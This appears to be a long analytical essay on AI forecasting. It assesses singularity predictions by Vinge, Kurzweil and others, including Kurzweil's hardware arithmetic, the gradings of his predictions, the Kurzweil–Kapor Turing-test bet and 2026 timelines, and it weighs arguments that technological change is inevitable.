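The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this debate focuses on the wrong limit on change. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Fast invention does not remove the limits on how quickly the later stages can happen. A hospital needs evidence that a system is safe, and a firm may have to reorganise before it gains much, as factories did with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

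A survey of over 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, supports them so far. About nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

This argument is much weaker as an objection to AI that improves AI, because AI companies are the first to use their own models. They need no outside approval to use a new model for research, they understand it better than anyone else, and much of their work is digital with clear measures of success. At Anthropic, the share of code written by hand fell from almost all to less than a fifth in about 16 months. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time inside a few companies while most hospitals and factories worked much as before.

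AI may also need less adoption to cause harm than to bring benefits. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to make each dose of a vaccine and give it to a patient, so slow adoption would delay the protection more than the threat.

But adoption affects the loop through funding. AI companies buy chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect future revenue, and both depend on what customers will pay. Slow adoption by ordinary firms would therefore limit how fast AI could improve itself if experiments need ever more computing power, but it would hardly matter if research can progress on a fixed number of chips.

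## The singularity forecasts for around 2030 and how they have fared

Models of AI-led research show how fast progress might become, but they don't give a year for the singularity. The best-known dates come mostly from the 1990s and 2000s, when several writers extrapolated the price of computing to estimate when a machine could match a human brain.

### Three events and their dates

The claim that the singularity will arrive around 2030 usually mixes up three forecasts about different events.

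Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and the deadline in a forecast of "within thirty years" moves each time someone repeats it. Vinge treated this event as practically the same as the singularity because he thought the posthuman era might begin within months or even days of it.

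Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, judged by whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation. He puts the singularity in 2045, when he expects machines to have expanded human intelligence enough to transform life. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, notes that he refuses to call the early 2030s a singularity because he thinks the change will not yet be profound enough.

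So Kurzweil does not forecast a singularity around 2030. People get that date from him by combining his 2029 with Vinge's definition.

### Where the earlier dates came from

Vinge gave no calculation for his window, but he described a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window is almost the same, although he expected the software to take longer than the hardware.

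The participants disagreed widely about how far computers had to go to match the brain. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of 1,000 of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. The two estimates differ by about 23 doublings of computing power, which would take 23 years at one doubling a year and 58 years at one every two and a half years. Uncertainty about neurons alone could therefore move the date by decades.

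Moravec explained his estimate of the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that level in the 2020s and robots to reach human intelligence by 2040.

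Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, formed his forecast after reading Kurzweil. He reasoned that computing power and data would grow exponentially, making learning algorithms more valuable. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he gave a probability distribution for human-level AI that peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In a 2023 interview, he still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

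The AI researcher Ben Goertzel based his forecast more on confidence in his own designs than on a trend. In the title of a 2006 talk, he promised a positive singularity in ten years "if we really, really try". The ten years ended in 2016, but the forecast is almost impossible to refute because he can reply that nobody tried hard enough. In 2024 he thought human-level AI was plausible within three to eight years.

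*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 of conference participants, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent. The most cited authors gave 2050 for a 50 per cent chance. Respondents also saw a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was therefore early by the standards of the field, but it fell between the median dates for a 10 per cent and a 50 per cent chance.

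### Kurzweil's hardware calculation

Kurzweil's argument starts with the brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

His 2005 book uses 10¹⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020, which left about a decade to develop the software before 2029.

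Kurzweil dated the singularity by comparing the computing power of the world's new computers with that of all human brains combined. Ten billion brains, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations per second, would together perform 10²⁶ per second. The table follows the reconstruction by AI Impacts, using the lower end of his range for the early 2030s.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
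| World spending on computing per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New computing capacity per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1 billion |

Getting from the first column to the second requires computing per dollar to improve a billionfold in about 14 years, which means doubling 30 times, or once every five to six months. Kurzweil could assume this because doubling times shrink under his law of accelerating returns. But computing per dollar on graphics processors doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and 30 doublings at that pace would take 75 years. That would put the date after 2100, even if $1,000 did buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s.

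The earlier crossover is also late. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,600 in 2022, does about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000. This is nearly 200 times less than Kurzweil's figure for a brain. The card is several times faster in the less precise arithmetic that AI systems use, but still falls well short. Moravec's figure for a brain, 10¹⁴, is only twice what the card does per $1,000, so his forecast of cheap brain-scale hardware in the 2020s looks about right. Whether computers have caught up with the brain depends on which estimate is correct.

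Kurzweil also does not explain why the singularity should come when new machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts finds it unclear why matching all human brains in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. The forecast date depends on the threshold, and the hardware trend provides no reason to choose his.

The biggest omission is software. A Japanese supercomputer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011, but no human-level AI followed. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year. As AI Impacts points out, he never compared this progress with how much was needed, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

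Today's leading AI systems learned mainly from text and other human data, not from brain scans. They also run in data centres worth billions of dollars, so their developers did not have to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost $1,000. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date and the importance of computing power, but largely wrong about how it would be built.

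Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* repeats both dates, 2029 and 2045, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. But his prediction for 2045 has changed, and he now says that people will expand their intelligence a millionfold by then. If everyone on Earth did so, total human intelligence would be a million times today's, one-thousandth of the billionfold increase he used to derive the date. He doesn't mention a year in his latest remarks, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). He argues there that machines that use language are a way for people to expand who they are, because people made them.

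### Gradings of Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book also made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of those for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a year or two, which gave him an accuracy of 86 per cent. He still claims that figure, according to *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

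Independent assessors were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. The table also includes a later assessment, reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, in which 34 volunteers rated 105 statements.

| Assessment | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
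|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil himself | 86% | not comparable |
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009, second volunteer group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Part of the gap comes from how people divide and interpret the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, which let one assessor mark the first false and the second true. Splitting can also lower Kurzweil's score, because several statements may depend on a single wrong one. The five statements on the 2019 list that assessors unanimously judged false were all about virtual reality or lifelike remote presence.

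These percentages are hard to interpret because nobody knows how other writers in 1999 would have scored on equally detailed predictions. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was far above chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. Assessors gave one of their highest accuracy ratings for 2019 to his prediction that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made, which was far from obvious in 1999.

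Supporters often say that Kurzweil is right about what will happen and merely early. Human-level AI would arrive in 2039 if he is a decade early, or in 2059 if the thirty years he allowed from 1999 turn out to be sixty. Neither rule is well established, and some of his software predictions came true on time. But this defence gives up the timing, which is the most important part of the forecast. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil says he began studying rates of change because technology companies mostly fail through bad timing, rather than because they can't build what they planned.

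### The record of other AI forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012) examined 257 statements about the future of AI made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 were predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The rest included plans, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it, and claims that AI would be impossible without some new idea.

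More than a third of those predictions put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions whose dates had already passed and predictions by people with no expertise in AI followed the same pattern, so experts seemed to have no advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes, in the hope of benefiting, and found no evidence for it.

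A forecast that always stays about twenty years away contains little information about AI. Forecasters may favor twenty years because it is close enough to matter but too far off for anyone to check soon. This pattern is a good reason to distrust a lone expert's date, but it can't show that AI will take longer than forecasters expect, because even people who always answer "twenty years" will eventually be right.

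Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases. The earliest was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, at which AI became a field of research. Its organisers, who included some of the best-informed people in the world, expected a small group to make significant progress on language, abstraction and machine learning in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues drew the general lesson that forecasters should be much less certain.

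Recent forecasts have often underestimated progress instead. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasters have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, so we can't tell from their past errors which way to correct a forecast made today.

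### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is easier to check than most forecasts because he agreed in advance on how to test it. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice. The test is based on a 1950 proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing, who did not specify how long the conversation should last or how expert the judges should be.

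In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) set out the missing details. Three human judges exchange text messages with one computer and three people, whose job is to seem as human as they can. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The participants may lie about their histories. The three people must not have enhanced their intelligence with machines, whether through implants or an external computer.

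To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four participants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second condition stops the computer from winning merely because the judges believe everyone is human. Suppose the judges give the computer ranks of 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the most human. Its median is 3, so it passes only if at least two of the people have a median of 3 or lower. A session includes at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many of them the computer must pass. A committee with one member from each side and a third chosen jointly will settle such details.

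In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that a computer had passed a Turing test. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a reserved young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without that persona, they chose it only 36 per cent of the time.

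The experiment satisfies a common reading of Turing's proposal, but it would not win the bet. Its conversations lasted five minutes instead of two hours, and many interrogators spent them on small talk. The interrogators were students and paid online participants, whereas a committee that includes a representative of Kapor would presumably want judges who know how AI systems fail. In two hours, such a judge can return to earlier answers, teach the interviewee something new and see whether it remembers.

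Kurzweil had expected such disputes. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he foresaw a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed, and that he rejected one such claim, made on behalf of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman. In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus, answering Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030, which would mean that Kurzweil wins.

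Winning the bet would show less than Kurzweil claimed when he made it. He and Turing treated convincing conversation as evidence of general human-level intelligence, but GPT-4.5 could imitate a young person for five minutes and was far from able to do most people's jobs. A two-hour test is harder, but it doesn't require the computer to work on a project for months.

### What had happened by December 2026

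Vinge's forecast period runs to the end of 2030. AI systems already outperform most people at some intellectual work, most visibly mathematics. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased AI model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Mathematicians may need years to work through the papers. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used the company's model Claude to produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A correct proof would be extraordinary, but Vinge forecast an intelligence greater than ours in general.

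Vinge also predicted that, on the way to the singularity, machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs and "true technological unemployment" would finally arrive. Machines have begun to take over such work in programming, but technological unemployment has not happened on a large scale, since about nine in ten of the executives in the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues saw no effect on employment at their firms. Vinge said a levelling-off of hardware performance in the early 2000s would be a sign that his forecast was failing. Clock speeds did stall, but total computing power kept rising.

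The human-level AI Kurzweil forecast has not arrived. Besides the Turing test, he now uses a much stricter definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which according to РИА Новости is a computer that can do any job or task better and faster than a person. The best models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares current AI to a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the AI doesn't keep learning from experience. Kurzweil has three years left for this forecast and nineteen for the singularity. Between the two, in the early 2030s, he expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to the cloud, but no such device is close to use in people.

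Computer hardware has roughly kept to Moravec's schedule, but robots have fallen behind it. He expected multipurpose robots in ordinary homes by about 2010, but the typical household robot at that time was a vacuum cleaner. Legg's forecast date of 2028 has not yet arrived. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022, and nothing that happened by then contradicts them.

### Forecasts current in 2026

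Newer forecasts mostly state a probability and define the event more carefully, though their definitions differ. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project revised their estimates. Company leaders also give dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide.

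| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI replaces all programmers at a leading AI company | mid-2028 |
| Tom's Guide, on Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a short Turing test, two exams and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, knowledge and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
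| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a professional in the top tenth at every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

All of these dates except Hassabis's are medians. The institute's dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, and its experts put the chance of that at 80 per cent. They therefore give about a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) that it arrives by 2050, and their median without that condition is later. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that science continues without disruption, so a war or a successful effort to slow AI down would make their dates too early.

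Most of the forecasts have moved earlier. The date for machines that can do every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. In 2020 the Metaculus date for general AI was about fifty years away, and since 2023 it has mostly stayed in the early 2030s. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 75 per cent chance of general AI by 2100 and about 20 per cent by 2050. That implies about a one-in-four chance of general AI by 2050 if it arrives this century at all. Their new median of 2047 implies a chance of more than half on the same condition, although the question has changed.

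The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over programming in 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast had slipped to late 2029 by the end of 2025, then moved up to mid-2028 in April 2026. Hassabis said in a December 2025 interview that human-level AI might be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he was saying two to three, though outlets cite different earlier figures for him, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

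Such changes differ from the old pattern of a date that is always about twenty years away. The Metaculus date for general AI came forward by decades within three years, in response to visible progress. However, the institute's experts still give a median date 24 years ahead, within the 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 since 1999, which is unusually consistent, but it also means that he has not revised it in response to anything that has happened in AI since then, including the slower fall in the price of computing.

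### Why the dates differ by decades

Definitions account for much of the spread in forecasts. The best evidence comes from Grace and colleagues, who put two questions to people from the same population in the same survey. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks. Yet the median forecast for occupations was 69 years later than the median for tasks. People seem to picture something harder when a question mentions whole jobs, so many of them have no settled forecast for either event.

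The other definitions differ greatly in how much they require of AI. Kokotajlo's requires AI to master programming, the field where it has improved fastest and where programs can check many of the results. The institute's also requires AI to surpass excellent lawyers, teachers and managers, so its date depends on the occupation that takes AI the longest to master. Metaculus adds a physical task, so slow progress in robotics could delay its date even if AI did all office work.

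Forecasters also start from different evidence. The AI Futures Project extends trends such as METR's time horizons and assumes that AI will speed up AI research. Small changes in those assumptions can move its date for superintelligence by more than a decade. Forecasters who start from the slow spread of earlier technologies, or from the long history of premature AI forecasts, will give later dates without disputing any measurement of current systems.

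Neither group has a clearly better record. Trend-based forecasts predicted benchmark results after 2022 better than expert opinion did, which favours the earlier dates for software and mathematics. But the benchmarks are narrow, and the events in the table require abilities they do not cover. Hassabis himself lists continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems. If solving them takes a new idea, forecasters can't use the trends to predict when it will arrive.

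Two forecasters can also agree on most of the range of possible dates and still report single years that differ by a decade. A person whose median is 2032 may see a 20 per cent chance of arrival by 2028 and a 20 per cent chance of arrival after 2050. Forecasts can also be skewed towards later dates. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, but the average was 2081 because some respondents gave dates centuries away.

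### Claims that the singularity has begun

In 2026 several company leaders said the singularity had already begun. Kahn reports that Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in July. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in October, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, that it had begun that year. Hassabis said humanity was in its "foothills".

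Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated the singularity to 1 January 2026. Stripe's new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year, and the number of companies formed through its incorporation service had more than doubled. An analysis of US census data found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed flat. These figures are good evidence that AI helps people start businesses, but not that an intelligence greater than ours exists. The Collisons conceded that the term "singularity" is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

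The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that none of the executives has defined what he means. Two accounts of Clark's lecture partly confirm this, because they define the singularity differently. According to Kahn, Clark took it to be the moment when AI speeds up science beyond what people can easily keep up with. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays a Reuters account, describes it as AI development outpacing human control. The flood of mathematical papers is some evidence of a singularity in the first sense, at least in mathematics, but faster science alone doesn't show that people have lost control.

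Altman's version is milder still. Insights' *The Singularity Has Arrived* summarises his view that AI already amplifies human intelligence and contributes to its own development, even if this feels less dramatic than in science fiction. Much of that is true, but Vinge required machines more intelligent than people, and Good required a loop in which machines design their successors. AI systems now do a large part of the work on new models, but people still direct it and the measured speed-up remains modest. Calling this stage the singularity relies on a weaker definition than Vinge's or Good's. The leaders making these claims also run or own companies whose value depends on expectations about AI.

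Bostrom doubts that anyone could identify the moment. He compares it to crossing the event horizon of a black hole, where a falling traveller notices nothing but can no longer return. If he is right, the lack of a visible break in 2026 doesn't refute Altman or Musk, but no evidence from this year could confirm their claim either.

Clark did offer a scenario that people can check. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* describes an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American output rises from $30.8 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That requires growth of about 9 per cent a year for four years, several times the country's usual rate but far below the 30 per cent a year in Roodman's model of explosive growth. If American growth is still near 2 or 3 per cent a year in 2028, output would have to grow by more than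 15 per cent in each of the remaining two years to reach $44 trillion.

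## The argument that technological change is inevitable

Forecasts of when AI will arrive usually don't address whether people could prevent it. Müller and Bostrom, for instance, asked AI researchers to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. People who claim that AI can't be stopped therefore need a separate argument, and most appeal to the history of invention and to competition between companies and states.

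### What "inevitable" can mean

A technology can be inevitable in at least four senses, which the table applies to the telephone.

| What is inevitable | For the telephone | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention at some time | Someone would eventually have built one | Nothing that happens in a finite period |
| Invention by a certain date | Someone would have built one by about 1880 | The date passes without one |
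| A certain form | It would have become a device for private conversation | Another use wins elsewhere and lasts |
| Adoption by everyone | No country could have done without it | A country refuses it and prospers |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Two inventors filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, which suggests that someone would have built one at about that time. But how people would use it was less certain, since a Budapest company sent news and music to subscribers by telephone from 1893. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, similarly argues in *The Inevitable* (2016) that telephones were bound to come but the iPhone was not.

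### Types of technological determinism

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both. The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three versions of it in a 1990 article on Karl Marx.

In the normative version of the argument, technology seems to run by itself because people have stopped debating their goals and ask only what is efficient. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul's view is an example. He used "technique" to mean all the methods people choose for their efficiency, and he thought these choices were free only in name. The normative version implies that people could in principle regain control by valuing something other than efficiency.

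According to the nomological version, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want. The economist Robert Heilbroner came close to this view in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that no society could reach hydroelectric power before mastering steam, or nuclear power before mastering electricity. But he also thought technology dominated society mainly in periods when people had released the forces of technical change but had not yet built institutions to control them.

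In the third version, which Bimber associated with the American political theorist Langdon Winner, technology escapes control because its effects surprise everyone. Bimber accepted only the nomological version as real technological determinism, because surprising effects leave the future open and norms belong to people.

Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, groups the theories by how technology affects society. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he describes "technological politics", in which designers build their aims into objects, such as the straight boulevards of Paris that made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. "Technological momentum" comes from sunk costs, as when a city built for cars becomes hard to change. He also includes the unintended consequences Winner described,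 and long-run trends that no individual seems able to alter.

Few of these writers think people have no influence. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, treat technological and social determinism as the ends of a continuum. The argument that AI can't be stopped depends on a position near the nomological end, because neither sunk costs nor surprises prevent a government from banning a technology before anyone has built it.

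### The argument in premises

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend such a position. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Their argument has roughly this structure:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies arrive in roughly the same order everywhere.
2. Someone makes an invention soon after its prerequisites exist.
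3. Competition forces people to adopt any invention that brings a quick and overwhelming advantage.
4. A ban can therefore delay such a technology but can't prevent it.

On the order of invention, Barnett and colleagues cite societies that developed separately as evidence that a problem often has only one efficient solution. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had had no contact for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities on rectangular grids, a concept of zero, currency and tax officials.

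Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous discoveries as evidence that the timing of technological change is inevitable. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. The sociologist Robert Merton held that multiple discoveries are normal in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. As a more recent example, Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

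Vinge relied on competition alone, so his argument does not depend on a fixed order of invention or on simultaneous discoveries. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more abstract version of the argument. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. The conjecture sets no date, so it concerns only the first sense of "inevitable" in the table, and someone can accept it and still think that a government could delay a technology for a thousand years. Development could also cease. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* discusses extinction, recurrent collapse and a lasting plateau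 as possible futures, and extinction at least would end all development.

### Dafoe's account of competition

Barnett and colleagues mostly assume that competition can make people adopt new technology, while Dafoe explains how it does so. The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device merely opens a door and doesn't compel anyone to enter. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

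If one group uses an invention to become richer or stronger, its neighbours can adopt the invention too, or carry on without it and gradually lose land, trade or people to that group. Either way, most of the groups that remain will use the invention, even if every group would have preferred a world without it.

Dafoe describes several levels of this selection. Individuals and cultures choose freely at the lowest levels, but a way of life needs resources to continue, so it faces economic and, eventually, military pressure. He puts the natural environment above both, since a society that defeats all its rivals can still ruin the land it lives on.

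The competition rarely has to take place, because governments and firms imagine what rivals might do and adapt in advance, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. He acknowledges that it makes his theory hard to test, because a historian who reads the records will find officials talking about national greatness or profit, and can reasonably conclude that ideology drove the decision.

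Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had openly resisted the pressure, and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The regime lasted about 250 years, kept most foreigners out and placed the samurai at the top of society. In his account, it gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, demanded that Japan open to trade and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, after which Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

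Dafoe overstates how completely Japan gave up guns. Gunsmiths in towns such as Kunitomo and Sakai kept making matchlocks, and farmers used them against wild animals. Japan still had guns in 1853, but it had missed two centuries of improvements in guns and ships. This doesn't undermine his main point that Japan could go its own way only until a stronger power chose to interfere.

Japan's case is also evidence for choice, since it lasted more than two centuries. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan had that choice because it was an island and hard to invade. One country can't establish how often competition overrides such a choice, and Dafoe admits that most cases are less clear. He mentions British electricity, which local power stations supplied until, he says, the cost became excessive around the Second World War. But Parliament had voted for a national grid in 1926, so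 economic pressure seems to have brought about the change without a war.

Dafoe thinks people have more control over technology in some conditions than in others. They have more freedom in small-scale decisions than over the direction of a whole civilisation. Military competition has declined, though politicians still respond to claims that their country is falling behind an adversary. Choices made before a large investment matter more than later ones, because money and expertise then tie people to the path they chose. He also thinks that if states could coordinate globally, they could use AI only as far as was safe. The pressure he describes depends on rivalry, so an agreement that rivals kept would remove much of it.

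### Whether inventions have a fixed order

The premise about order is true of inventions that depend on each other. Nobody could have built the internet before computers. But many inventions are independent, so people could make them in any order. Even two separate chains of five inventions, each with a fixed order, could be combined in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 different orders.

Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, uses this point to argue that people can choose which technologies come first. For example, tools for attacking computers need not, in principle, come before tools for defending them. Advocates call this approach differential technological development. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car.

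Drago also disputes the evidence from separate societies. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts or barrows, although they had good roads. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and similarly complex machines did not reappear until at least the fourteenth century AD. These examples count against the claim that an efficient solution always appears once its ingredients exist, but less so against the claim that it appears eventually. An isolated society a thousand years ago was also presumably under less pressure than a company is today.

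Choosing the order is hard in practice because, as Dafoe points out, someone has to find two feasible paths and then predict where each leads. Reliably doing even the first would be very valuable commercially. Companies may also have been about to do the same work themselves. Researchers concerned about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but Dafoe suggests that without them it might have come perhaps two years later, because companies needed it to make usable products. He still considers safety research a good investment, especially on problems that won't trouble customers until systems are much more powerful.

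### What simultaneous discovery shows

A list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out everything that nobody discovered. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, offered a model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that shows why this matters. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The number of people who reach for any particular apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance that exactly n people do so is

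e^(−1)/n!

The table compares the model with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had collected.

| Number of discoverers | Price's model, per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | nobody can count these |
| 1 | 368 | not included |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The model fits fairly well up to four discoverers, but it predicts that more than a third of the apples stay on the tree. Simultaneous discoveries can therefore be frequent even if many feasible inventions go unmade, at least for a time.

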